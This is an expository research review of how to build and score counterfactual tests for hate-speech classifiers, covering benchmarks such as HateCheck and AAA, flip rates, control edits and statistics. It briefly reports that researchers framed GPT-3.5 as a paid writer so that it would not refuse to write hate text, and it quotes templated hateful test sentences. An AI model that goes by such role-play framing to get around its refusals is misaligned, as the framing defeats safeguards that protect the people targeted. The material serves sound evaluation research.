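The last strategy edits the text without changing its label, as this test requires. To find the cue words, the tool fits a simple word-counting model to the training data and takes the 100 words that most strongly predict abuse. It then removes any of these words that appear in HurtLex, a dictionary of hurtful words, because a slur in a hashtag could make the post abusive.

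To build the quotation frames, the team started with about 925,000 English tweets that contained quotation marks and blanked out the quoted words. They picked five good frames by hand and used a language model for tweets to rank the rest by similarity to those five. Three annotators read the top 9,000 between them and rejected a frame if they could think of any reasonable message that it would seem to endorse. This left 317 frames, and a final annotator approved 99.4% of them.

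Most of the frames express disagreement, but an experimenter should leave out those that only report what somebody said.

For the other three strategies, three annotators checked 100 finished texts each. All three approved every text with harmless cues and 94% of those with added abuse, but only 87% of those with abusive cues. The errors came from one misogynist slur that was missing from HurtLex, so the tool treated it as a safe hashtag. The mistake is easy to fix, but the team found it only through this manual check.

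The AAA score combines the share of correct predictions under each strategy:

AAA = (q × a × h × c)^(1/4)

The four letters stand for quoting abuse, adding abuse, adding harmless cues and adding abusive cues. The AAA score is the geometric mean of the four results, so a single bad result lowers it sharply. A classifier with 100% on three strategies and 1% on the fourth would have an arithmetic mean of 75% but an AAA score of 32%. A classifier that labels everything "non-abusive" scores 0.

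Some classifiers delete hashtags before classifying a text, so they would pass both hashtag strategies without any skill. To detect this, the tool turns every word of the test set into a hashtag and measures accuracy again. If accuracy drops significantly, the tool sets both hashtag results to 0.

The score counts correct answers on the edited texts whether or not the classifier got the originals right, so it is not a flip rate. An experimenter who also keeps the predictions for the originals can still use the strategies.

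#### Edits by trained people

People can tailor an addition to each post, which is impossible with a fixed list of frames or hashtags. Vidgen and colleagues told their annotators to make the smallest edit that left the text realistic, clearly within the definition of its new label and different enough to add variety to the dataset. A second annotator checked every edit, and an expert reviewed any that were rejected. The same rules suit label-preserving edits, except that the text must still clearly meet the definition of its original label.

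More realistic texts are harder to label. In the second round of the project, annotators mostly invented their entries, and agreement on the original entries was 0.815 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the next two rounds they modelled their entries on real hateful posts, and agreement fell to 0.55 and then 0.52. Part of the reason is that subtle hostility, which annotators dispute more often, rose from 15% to 29% of the hateful entries. An experimenter who starts from realistic posts should therefore expect to discard many more of them than HateCheck did.

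#### Texts from a language model

Jin and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI released in 2022, to write the texts. They prompted it to act as a paid writer for a hate speech research project so that it wouldn't refuse. It produced 5,874 texts, of which 4,731 passed an automatic filter.

The filter was a second model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Negated hate, such as "No [GROUP] deserves to die", passed only if the filter detected a negation and, after deleting the negating words, detected hate in the remaining text.

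The generated texts repeated each other less than HateCheck's did. They also had much lower perplexity (22 against 67), a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The team took the lower perplexity as a sign that the texts were natural, but it is weak evidence, because text written by one language model is likely to be predictable to another.

Human checks are more informative. Crowd workers judged whether 951 of the unfiltered texts were hateful, with a kappa of 0.63. Among the texts that passed the filter, 92.7% had the intended label. That is good for a cheap method, but about one text in 14 still has the wrong label. If a good classifier flips on only 3% of pairs, labelling errors would outnumber the flips.

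The same workers hardly agreed on whether a text tested the intended function (kappa 0.05). One expert judged that 88.6% of the filtered texts did. Checking this requires understanding the purpose of each test, and crowd workers paid by the task may not read the instructions closely.

GPT-3.5 did worst on some of the texts most important for this test. It wrote a proud statement with no slur in it when asked for reclaimed slurs, and it wrote about the call to prayer in Islam when asked for harmless words that look like slurs. HateCheck used handwritten texts for both categories.

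GPT-HateCheck also consists of separate texts, whereas a flip test needs pairs. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) had three models make small edits to existing posts, meant to reverse each post's label. Two of the researchers labelled 300 of the hate speech edits without seeing the originals, and found that the label had not changed in 70% of them. ChatGPT did best, but it still failed in 42% of its edits. It also changed 14.5 words or word parts per post on average, compared with 6.7 for human editors.

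These edits were meant to change the label, so the figures don't show how often a model would change it when asked to preserve it. Both studies also used models from 2023 or earlier, and current models follow such instructions much better. But the experimenter still has to measure the error rate on the actual test set, which requires human labels.

### How construction fails

The most serious failure is an edit that changes the meaning. This failure is apparent when annotators who haven't seen the original give the edited text a different label or disagree with each other.

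An unnatural sentence can keep its label and still spoil the test, because the classifier may react to the odd wording. Automatic word swaps are especially likely to produce such sentences. In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) asked crowd workers whether altered hate speech examples could plausibly have come from a person. The workers accepted 53% of the texts from one common word-swapping method, 27% from another, and 73% from the team's own method, which writes a new text around the words that most influenced the classifier. Unnatural edits can also be detected through the controls, where the classifier's predictions will flip more often than they should for harmless additions.

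If every pair uses the same stock phrase, such as the threat "I'm going to kill my brother", the experiment measures how the classifier reacts to that sentence and provides little evidence about threats in general. Experimenters can detect this problem by swapping in a different phrase and checking whether the flip rate changes sharply. Vidgen and colleagues banned templates after their second round because a classifier could learn them too easily.

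One writer's habits can have a similar effect. When the same team tested their classifier on texts by annotators whose writing wasn't in the training data, its performance dropped substantially. Several people should therefore write the additions.

Adding text to a post changes its length as well as its content, and the effects of the two are easy to confuse. An earlier method that Calabrese and colleagues criticise added 10 to 50 words to tweets, which could more than double their length. Separating the effect of length from that of content requires controls of equal length.

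A language model may also refuse to write hostile text, or write something milder than the experimenter asked for. Refusals leave gaps in the dataset, which are a problem if they mostly affect certain groups or slurs. Sen and colleagues found that ChatGPT refused some requests and fulfilled others under the same prompt. Jin and colleagues briefly tried Meta's Llama 2, which held back far more than GPT-3.5. Experimenters can find the gaps by counting the finished texts for each group.

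Softened texts are harder to notice than refusals because they stay in the dataset. Refusals and unchanged texts together removed only 80 of the 5,759 harmless posts that ChatGPT was supposed to make hateful. Edits that failed to change the label were far more common. Searching every text for the intended slur or threat catches the worst cases.

### Care for annotators and for what is released

Annotators on these projects read hateful text for days or months, and many have personal experience of it. Eight of HateCheck's ten annotators had been targets of online abuse. Röttger and colleagues paid them £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage, including for training and meetings, and kept in touch with them by messaging throughout the work. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators had a daily meeting.

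Crowd workers are harder to look after because the researchers never meet them. Gabriel and colleagues asked for consent, warned workers before showing any examples and gave them a crisis line number. Jin and colleagues admitted only adults who said they were comfortable with such material. Experimenters can also reduce exposure by using placeholders such as [GROUP] for a first check of the wording and showing annotators the real slur only where the label depends on it.

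Publishing the texts lets others repeat the test, but it also puts more hateful text into circulation. Vidgen and colleagues considered whether somebody might misuse their dataset to train a model to write hate or to learn what gets past moderation. They thought both unlikely, partly because earlier research had already described the weaknesses. Jin and colleagues were more cautious and planned to review each request for access. Using real posts also raises a privacy problem. AAA's frames contain no usernames or links, but its designers admit that a reader might still trace some frames to the original tweets.

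Publishing the test pairs can also make them less reliable, because later models may be trained on them. Sen and colleagues warn that ChatGPT's high scores on HateCheck may be partly due to HateCheck being in its training data. An experimenter who wants to reuse a set of pairs on later models should publish the method and some examples, and keep the rest private.

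## Measuring how often predictions flip

After confirming the labels, the experimenter runs the classifier on every original and every edited text and counts how often its prediction changes. There are several ways to count these changes, and they measure different things.

A hypothetical test uses 200 harmless texts. The experimenter adds to each a quoted threat that the writer condemns, so the gold label stays "not hateful". The classifier gets 190 of the originals right and labels the other 10 "hateful". After the edit, 76 of the 190 flip to "hateful" and 2 of the 10 flip to "not hateful". In the table, f(x) is the prediction for the original, f(x′) the prediction for the edited text, and y the gold label.

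| Measure | Pairs counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate over all pairs | f(x) ≠ f(x′) | all pairs | 78/200 = 39.0% |
| Flip rate among correct originals | f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y | pairs with f(x) = y | 76/190 = 40.0% |
| Flips to "hateful" | "not hateful" becomes "hateful" | originals predicted "not hateful" | 76/190 = 40.0% |
| Flips to "not hateful" | "hateful" becomes "not hateful" | originals predicted "hateful" | 2/10 = 20.0% |

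The flip rate among correct originals is the most useful for finding surface cues, because each of these flips is a new error that appeared after the edit. Here every text is harmless, so this rate equals the rate of flips to "hateful". In a test that also includes hateful originals, it would mix harmless posts newly labeled "hateful", which a platform would wrongly remove, with hateful posts newly labeled "not hateful", which it would miss. A tester should therefore report the two directions separately.

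Malik, Ng and colleagues (*Who Speaks Matters*, 2024) put 3,000 posts into frames such as "The Indian person said, '…'" and asked four language models whether each was hateful. GPT-4-turbo's prediction flipped on about 2% of posts, and Llama-3-8B's on 12% to 24%, depending on the ethnicity in the frame. But 2,400 of the posts were not hateful, so these rates mostly describe harmless posts. In the two larger models, "hateful" predictions were more likely to flip than "not hateful" ones, which mostly stayed the same.

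### Why accuracy on the edited texts is not a flip rate

In the hypothetical test, 39% of predictions change, but accuracy falls by only 37 points, from 95% to 58%, because the two repaired errors cancel two of the new ones. In other tests, repaired and new errors cancel nearly completely. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool for making small edits to test questions. Swapping easily confused words left every model's accuracy almost unchanged but changed about 50 of each model's answers.

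Accuracy on the edited texts alone reveals even less, since a classifier that scores 58% may have scored 58% on the originals too and never flipped. If the accuracy on the originals (A) and on the edited texts (A′) are both known, they set limits on the flip rate. For a classifier with two labels and an edit that preserves the gold label,

|A − A′| ≤ flip rate ≤ (1 − A) + (1 − A′)

A classifier that is 90% accurate on both the original and the modified texts can have any flip rate from 0% to 20%. The rate is low if its errors fall on both texts of the same pairs, and high if they fall on different pairs.

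Wang and Song measured this overlap on 1,446 label-preserving pairs from HateCheck, each linking a statement to a version with altered spelling. For one of their four models, errors on the two texts had a correlation of 0.55, so it tended to miss both and flipped less often than its accuracy would suggest. They consider the share of pairs with both texts right nearly redundant, because for this model it was only 0.7 points higher than independent errors would produce. But if J is that share and A and A′ are the accuracies on the two texts, the flip rate is A + A′ − 2J, so a 0.7-point increase in J lowers the flip rate by 1.4 points, which is a lot for a model that rarely errs.

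### Score shifts and thresholds

If the classifier returns a score, the experimenter can also measure the score shift, s(x′) − s(x), which, unlike the flip rate, doesn't depend on a threshold. In the hypothetical example below, an edit raises the scores of four harmless texts by 0.25 each.

| Score before | Score after | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.35 | flips | no flip | no flip |
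| 0.32 | 0.57 | already "hateful" | flips | no flip |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | already "hateful" | flips | no flip |
| 0.48 | 0.73 | already "hateful" | flips | flips |

The flip rate over all pairs is 25% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 25% at 0.7, although the scores are the same. Two classifiers with different thresholds may therefore have different flip rates even if the threat changes their scores in the same way. At 0.3, the flip rate among correct originals is 100%, because the classifier gets only one original right and that one flips.

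Thresholds have a similar effect on real data. Yue and Vance, in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 rate news comments for toxicity from 0 to 100. Crowd raters found that toxicity fell slightly as reply threads got deeper, but the model's ratings suggested a rise. When the researchers counted the top 30% of ratings as toxic, the model's trend was 1.22 percentage points per reply level above the crowd's. The gap shrank to 0.49 points when they used the same ratings but counted only the top 7.5% or so as toxic, which matched the crowd's share.

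Testers should report both measures where they can. The flip rate shows how many posts would receive a different decision, and the score shift can reveal effects too small to change a decision.

### Comparing with a harmless edit

Some classifiers flip often whatever the edit. A control edit measures this background rate, and the experimenter subtracts it:

excess flip rate = flip rate after the test edit − flip rate after the control edit

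The subtraction can change the conclusion. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) took 919 questions about medical diagnosis in which the patient's gender should make no difference, and swapped words such as "he" and "she". A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer in 14.9% of cases, which looks like gender bias. But when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The gap is about seven questions, and chance would produce one at least that large more than a quarter of the time. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer in 7.4% of cases after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a difference that was statistically significant but small.

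Yang and colleagues matched each paraphrase to its gender swap in size. They measured the share of a text's tokens (words or parts of words) that the swap changed, then gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. In a separate check with paraphrases of different sizes, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%. A control much smaller than the test edit therefore makes the edit's effect look larger than it is.

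They also tried a simpler control, which put the same irrelevant sentence before every text: "A family member came with me to the appointment." This sentence is easy to write and check, but its fixed length can't match the length of each test edit.

They used both controls to repeat an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. It used 100 patient descriptions and four edits: swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain language such as "maybe", and adding expressive language such as "really" and exclamations. Combining the four edits with three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. Only 5 of the 120 stayed significant when compared with the matched paraphrase, all of them for expressive language on the smaller model. When the question was whether the patient could manage at home, expressive language flipped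 answers 17 points more often than the matched paraphrase did and 26 points more often than the fixed sentence, which was much shorter.

It is interesting that the expressive language edit survived, because it is the closest of the four to the angry tone in a hate test. But heavy rewrites were poorly matched. Of 196 edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 had a paraphrase within the tolerance, and the paraphrases for the rest changed too little. Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because half of the paraphrases for expressive language reached at least 97% of their target.

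A sample of 100 texts is too small to detect a small effect, so the 115 non-significant tests don't prove that the edits had no effect. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, which would raise the background rate and hide a real effect. The method can detect a large effect. When the researchers swapped the gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases.

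The harmless edits used as controls need checking as much as the test edits do. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used two language models to judge whether such edits preserved the text's meaning and fluency. One model accepted 44% to 72% of them, depending on the dataset, and the other accepted 88% to 97%. In one dataset, the harmless edits were also smaller than the human rewrites they were meant to match.

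Yue and Vance used closely matched edits to test whether the word "you" makes a comment seem toxic. They had Claude Sonnet paraphrase harmless comments in two ways, one that kept "you" and one that used the third person. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified 26.7% of the "you" versions as toxic, compared with 18.1% of the third-person versions. Both sets were paraphrases, so rewording alone can't explain the gap.

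Malik and colleagues had no control edit, so the flips they measured may come partly from the quotation marks or the mention of a speaker. The differences between ethnicities are more reliable because the added wording was otherwise the same. Llama-3-8B's predictions flipped on 24.0% of posts attributed to an African-American person and 12.7% of those attributed to a British person.

### Measuring changes in probability

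Two of the five measures that Yang and colleagues used compare the model's probabilities for each answer instead of its final choice. They preferred one of these, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, to the flip rate. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after the edit, and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k))

The sum runs over the possible answers k. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For example, if an edit lowers the probability of "not hateful" from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence is about 0.02. If it lowers the probability to 0.05, the divergence is about 0.71. At a threshold of 0.5, only the second edit flips the prediction.

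To compare a test edit with its control, the researchers calculate for each text

d = JSD(original, test edit) − JSD(original, control edit)

A paired t-test then checks whether the average d exceeds zero by more than chance would explain. Pairing compares each text with itself, which removes much of the variation between texts. In simulations, this test often detected moderate effects that a comparison of flip rates missed.

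Computing the divergence requires probabilities that many commercial language models don't provide. Unlike the signed score shift, the divergence also doesn't show direction, so an added threat that makes "hateful" less likely counts the same as one that makes it more likely.

A significant shift can also be too small to matter in practice. Yang and colleagues had a model decide whether 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Rewriting a biography to make its subject female reliably moved the model towards "nurse", but it flipped only 0.7 percentage points more predictions than paraphrasing did, because most biographies were far from the decision boundary. This is evidence that the model uses gender as a cue, but few people would receive a different label because of it.

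### Testing the excess

Suppose the experimenter in the first hypothetical example also adds a neutral sentence of the same length to the 190 texts that the classifier got right. Of these, 8 flip (4.2%), compared with 76 after the quoted threat (40.0%). The excess is 35.8 points. To test whether chance could explain it, the experimenter needs to know which texts flipped under each edit:

| | Flips after the neutral sentence | Doesn't flip after the neutral sentence |
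|---|---|---|
| **Flips after the threat** | 4 | 72 |
| **Doesn't flip after the threat** | 4 | 110 |

McNemar's test uses only the texts on which the two edits had different effects. If b texts flip only after the threat and c only after the control, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (72 − 4)² / (72 + 4) = 60.8

If the threat and the neutral sentence were equally likely to cause a flip, the 76 texts should split into two groups of about 38. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, and 60.8 less than once in a trillion times. The test doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the experimenter should also report the excess with a confidence interval, here about 28 to 43 points. If b + c is below about 25, an exact binomial test is safer.

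Yang and colleagues tested flip rates with a bootstrap instead. They built 1,000 new sets, each the size of their original collection, by drawing texts from it at random with repeats allowed. Each text kept both of its edits, so the comparison stayed paired. They then counted how many sets had an excess of zero or less.

Experimenters who run many comparisons will find some significant differences by chance, whichever test they choose. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of comparing four equally good models in pairs, which takes six tests. With a 5% error rate for each test, the chance of at least one false finding is up to 26%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues applied it within groups of 12 tests, so each result needed a p-value below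 about 0.004.

### Texts from the same template

McNemar's test assumes that the texts are independent. Suppose the 190 texts come from 38 templates, each filled in with five different groups. If the five versions always flip together, the experimenter has only 38 independent observations, and the statistic falls to a fifth of its value, about 12.2. That is still strong evidence, but a statistic of 10 would fall to 2 and no longer be significant.

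Real templates usually lie between these extremes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which grow as results within a group become more similar. A group counts as one observation if its results are identical, and the usual formula applies if they are unrelated. An experimenter using a bootstrap can draw whole templates instead of single texts, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does for grouped items. Paraphrases of one text also form a group, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps them together for this reason.

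Wang and Song tested whether predictions depended on the group named in a hateful statement, and they sampled whole templates to do so. Changing only the group flipped the prediction on 10.5% of the hateful templates for one model (interval 7.4% to 13.8%) and on 0.9% for another.

### Different seeds and repeated runs

A number called the seed fixes the random choices made in training a classifier, such as the order of the examples. Calabrese and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, five times on the same posts with different seeds. All five versions scored near 80% on F1, which here combines the share of flagged posts that are abusive with the share of abusive posts that the model flags. On AAA, which tests classifiers with quoted abuse and added cue words, their scores ranged from 35.7 to 56.7.

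| Seed | F1 | AAA | Accuracy on HateCheck's attacks on individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 72.3 |
| 2 | 79.0 | 54.1 | 50.8 |
| 3 | 80.5 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| 4 | 80.7 | 47.2 | 56.9 |
| 5 | 80.7 | 35.7 | 52.3 |

Seeds 4 and 5 have identical F1 scores but are almost 12 points apart on AAA. Seeds 1 and 2 also tie on F1 but differ by more than 21 points on abuse aimed at individuals, which HateCheck labels "not hateful". Training examples alone evidently don't determine how a model treats such texts. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) found a similar pattern with toxicity classifiers. One model's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, while a measure of its unfairness ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

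A flip rate measured on one trained model describes only that model. To make a claim about a training method, the experimenter has to train several versions with different random seeds and report the range of flip rates. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) suggests another useful figure, the share of texts on which any two versions disagree. The texts are unedited, so these disagreements are caused only by the seed.

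A prompted language model can also change its answer when it receives the same text again, partly because of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At temperature 0 it should always choose the most probable word, but its answers still vary. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by Meta, gave nine models the same items ten times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Averaged over six datasets, the rate of changed verdicts ranged from 1.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning. On yes-or-no judgements of toxicity, the average was 5.1%, and it rose to 8.3% when the researchers added a random string that the model was supposed to ignore. They had deliberately chosen contestable texts, so ordinary posts should produce fewer changes. When Yue and Vance labelled about 60,000 news comments a second time, 2.4% of Claude Haiku's decisions changed.

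Rerunning the original texts sets a minimum that any flip rate should exceed, but it can't replace the control edit. Yang and colleagues sampled each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and found that the edit's effect exceeded random variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In only two of those 14 did it also exceed the effect of a paraphrase, though the two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for part of the difference.

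Random variation also affects the choice of originals. If the experimenter keeps every text that the model labelled correctly once, some will have been labelled correctly by chance and would flip on a second run without any edit. Keeping only texts that the model labels correctly on several runs reduces this problem. The control edit also helps, because these texts affect both flip rates.

### Refusals and unusable answers

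Language models sometimes refuse to classify a hostile text or give an answer that fits neither label. Malik and colleagues had to abandon tests of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, because it returned refusals. They also had Llama-3-8B rewrite their test posts in different dialects, and 372 of the 15,000 results were refusals. If a refusal message replaces a hateful post, a classifier that correctly labels the message "not hateful" appears to have flipped its prediction.

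Dropping cases where the model gives no valid answer can bias the result, because they are rarely a random sample. Yue and Vance left out 198 discussion threads in which Claude Sonnet did not give one of the permitted answers. Crowd raters had called 9% of the comments in those threads toxic, compared with 7.5% in the remaining threads.

A better approach is to count unusable answers separately and calculate the flip rate twice, first treating none of them as flips and then treating all of them as flips. Suppose the model gives no usable answer for 10 of the 190 texts after the threat is added, and 70 of the other 180 flip. The flip rate is then between 36.8% and 42.1%, compared with 38.9% if the 10 are dropped. The experimenter should also compare the number of refusals after the threat with the number after the control, since refusals that occur only with the threat show that the hostile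 words affect the model's output even if its label never changes.

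## Results when hate is quoted, negated or denounced

A sentence that repeats a hateful remark to reject it contains the same hostile words as the remark, so a classifier that relies on those words will classify both as hateful. Few other harmless texts test for this reliance so clearly, because somebody who calls a slogan hurtful is clearly not using it to attack anyone, and annotators rarely dispute the gold label.

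HateCheck has functional tests for text that negates hate, text that quotes hate to denounce it, and text that denounces hate without quoting it. Most of these texts also name a group, and a classifier may react to the name alone. Another test uses neutral statements that name a group, which helps separate the effect of the name from the effect of the hateful words.

### The first HateCheck results

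Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective API in December 2020, using its "identity attack" score, and compared it with their two BERT models. In the table, BERT-D is the model trained on 24,783 tweets and BERT-F is the one trained on 99,996. Every text in the table has the gold label "not hateful", and the percentages are the share of texts each classifier labelled correctly.

| Functional test | Example | Texts | BERT-D | BERT-F | Perspective API |
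|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement that names a group | "I live with two [GROUP]." | 126 | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% |
| Negated hate | "No [GROUP] deserves to die." | 133 | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Hate quoted and denounced | "Statements like '[GROUP] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 173 | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| Hate denounced by reference | "You have to stop calling [GROUP] disgusting." | 141 | 29.1% | 29.8% | 18.4% |

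All three classifiers scored below the 50% expected from random guessing whenever the writer rejected hate. Negation made almost no difference to their labels. Perspective labelled 100% of direct threats and 96.2% of the negated texts "hateful", while BERT-D labelled 87.2% of each "hateful".

The classifiers labelled text hateful a little less often when it denounced hate. Perspective labelled 95.7% of statements such as "All [GROUP] like them are vile" hateful, compared with 81.6% of the texts that object to such descriptions without quoting them. The difference was 18 percentage points for one BERT model and 14 for the other.

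The results on neutral statements show that the classifiers failed for different reasons. Perspective classified 84.1% of these statements correctly, so the name of a group was seldom enough to trigger it. Its accuracy fell to 15.6% on quoted denouncements, which suggests that the quoted hate caused the errors. BERT-D, however, labelled 79.4% of the neutral statements hateful, compared with 73.4% of the quoted denouncements. Its errors on quotations are therefore weak evidence that the quoted hate misled it, because the name of the group could have caused them all. BERT-F lies in between, with errors on 41.3% of the neutral statements and 67.1% of the quoted denouncements. The two BERT models have the same architecture, so Röttger and colleagues attribute such differences to the training data.

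SiftNinja labelled nearly every text "not hateful", including all the neutral statements, but it wrongly flagged 20.2% of the denouncements that quoted hate. It flagged only 10% of openly dehumanising statements such as "[GROUP] are scum". It flagged half of the texts with hateful slurs, so any slurs inside the quotations may explain part of the difference.

These results all compare sets of texts rather than matched pairs. A neutral statement and a denouncement differ in length, punctuation and subject, and a word such as "hurtful" may itself raise the score, so Perspective's 68.5-point fall in accuracy is not a flip rate. If Perspective had reached the same two accuracies on matched pairs, at least 81% of its correct predictions would have flipped.

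### Language models that confuse use with mention

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, looked for what causes language models to make these errors. They used hateful statements, each paired with a reply by an expert in counter-speech. One statement is that the members of a religious group are born greedy, and in the reply the expert traces this charge to medieval stereotypes. They also collected pairs of false claims and corrections, mostly about vaccines. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words that a reply shared with the original averaged 3.44 words.

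The researchers first asked three OpenAI models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 made the fewest errors on average, but it still mistook 20.0% of the mentions for uses, and 4.4% of the uses for mentions. GPT-3.5-turbo mistook fewer mentions for uses (6.8%) but more uses for mentions (20.0%).

They then asked whether the texts were hateful and added several older classifiers to the comparison. One was a version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection of statements about minorities, and another used RoBERTa.

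| Classifier | Counter-speech labelled "hateful" | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective API, "identity attack" | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| RoBERTa for hate speech | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

HateBERT labelled 24.4% of the counter-speech hateful but only 22.2% of the hate, so it was no better than guessing on these texts. GPT-4 had the lowest average of the two error rates (counter-speech flagged and hate missed), though it flagged about one in eleven counter-speech replies. Perspective's separate "insult" score flagged only 4.4% of the counter-speech but missed 61.1% of the hate.

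These rates are based on few texts. They are consistent with a sample of 90 replies, of which GPT-4 got eight wrong. Gligorić and colleagues report a margin of about five percentage points either way for GPT-4's rate.

They compared GPT-4's answers to the two questions to check whether confusing mention with use causes the wrong hate labels. Across the hate and misinformation replies, GPT-4 labelled 15.8% harmful when it had mistaken a mention for a use, and 4.5% when it had not. This fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because an unclear reply could cause both errors separately.

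Quotation marks seemed to increase errors, perhaps because people quote the most severe remarks word for word. GPT-4 mislabelled two of the seven replies to hate that contained quotation marks (28.6%) and six of the 83 that did not (7.2%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). It also mislabelled 25.0% of the corrections of false claims that contained quotation marks, against 9.8% of those that did not (p = 0.027).

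Quotation marks are rare in these expert replies, which also affects comparisons with HateCheck. Perspective got 84.4% of HateCheck's quoted denouncements wrong but only 21.1% of the replies. The lower error rate isn't evidence of progress, because most of the replies argue against a claim without repeating it in full and so contain less hateful wording than a HateCheck sentence built around a quotation.

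The error rate also varied by group. GPT-4 mislabelled 12.2% of the counter-speech about Jewish people, 4.8% about Muslims and 0.8% about migrants. The replies differed in more than the group's name, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from the name and how much from the stereotypes in the replies.

The training labels may cause part of the problem. Annotation projects often ask whether a text *contains* hateful or disrespectful language. A careful annotator could answer yes for a text that denounces such language, and a classifier trained on that answer would learn to flag denunciations. Gligorić and colleagues also cite a 2018 analysis that found mentions of toxic phrases among the false alarms of comment classifiers, including a comment by somebody who reported deleting an insult. GPT-4 made fewer errors when the prompt explained the difference between use and mention, which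 suggests that the model could often distinguish them but didn't do so by default.

### Counter-speech in an audit of commercial services

Platforms often buy moderation from a provider instead of building their own classifier. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five such services: OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective API, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024.

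The audit has no separate test for counter-speech, but two of the researchers read a random 5% of the services' errors on two datasets and sorted them by apparent cause. Their agreement on a shared sample was moderate to substantial (kappa 0.61). The errors they read included 928 harmless texts that a service had labelled hateful. To see which words had raised the score, they used SHAP, which masks words in different combinations and estimates how much each one contributes.

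| Apparent cause of the false alarm | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Negation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |

The figures for counter-speech are shares of each service's false alarms, not error rates on counter-speech. If counter-speech makes up 9% of a service's false alarms but only 1% of the harmless texts, the service flags it nine times as often as harmless text in general. If it makes up 9% of the false alarms and 20% of the harmless texts, the service flags it less than half as often as harmless text in general. The audit therefore shows that all five services still made this error in 2024, but not how likely they were to make it.

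A small share can still be a large number of posts, because on HateXplain, one of the two datasets, the services labelled between 41% and 77% of the harmless posts hateful.

Negation looks much less serious here than in HateCheck, where Perspective failed on nearly every negated text. The likely reason is that people seldom write sentences like "No [GROUP] deserves to die". HateCheck contains 133 such sentences regardless of how common they are, so its results show only how well a classifier handles them. The results of an audit of collected texts also depend on how often they occur. Researchers testing for surface cues need a figure like HateCheck's, and a platform estimating how many users it wrongly flags needs both kinds.

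One result is consistent across the two studies. Neutral mentions of a group made up only 6% of Perspective's false alarms, the lowest share of the five, and Perspective also did much better than the BERT models on HateCheck's neutral statements.

### How far newer models have improved

Newer language models can still have this problem. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested three small open models on HateCheck: Meta's Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Google's Flan-T5-XL. The models did worst on counter-speech such as "If you say 'I hate [GROUP]', then you are a bigot!" Llama, the best of the three overall, mislabelled 93.75% of these texts, a higher error rate than Perspective's in 2020.

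Defining hate in the prompt did not fix this. When HateCheck's own definition was added, Llama's overall macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes, fell from 84.8 to 76.7. Llama missed less hate but labelled more harmless texts hateful. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama had seen HateCheck during training, which would make its failure on counter-speech more striking.

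The clearest sign of progress comes from Wang and Song's September 2026 audit. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, a current Chinese model, correctly labelled 146 of HateCheck's 173 quoted denouncements, compared with 27 for Perspective in 2020. This reduced the error rate from 84.4% to 15.6%. In the cases it got wrong, MiniMax often identified the quotation but still flagged the text, once on the grounds that it "repeats a derogatory phrase".

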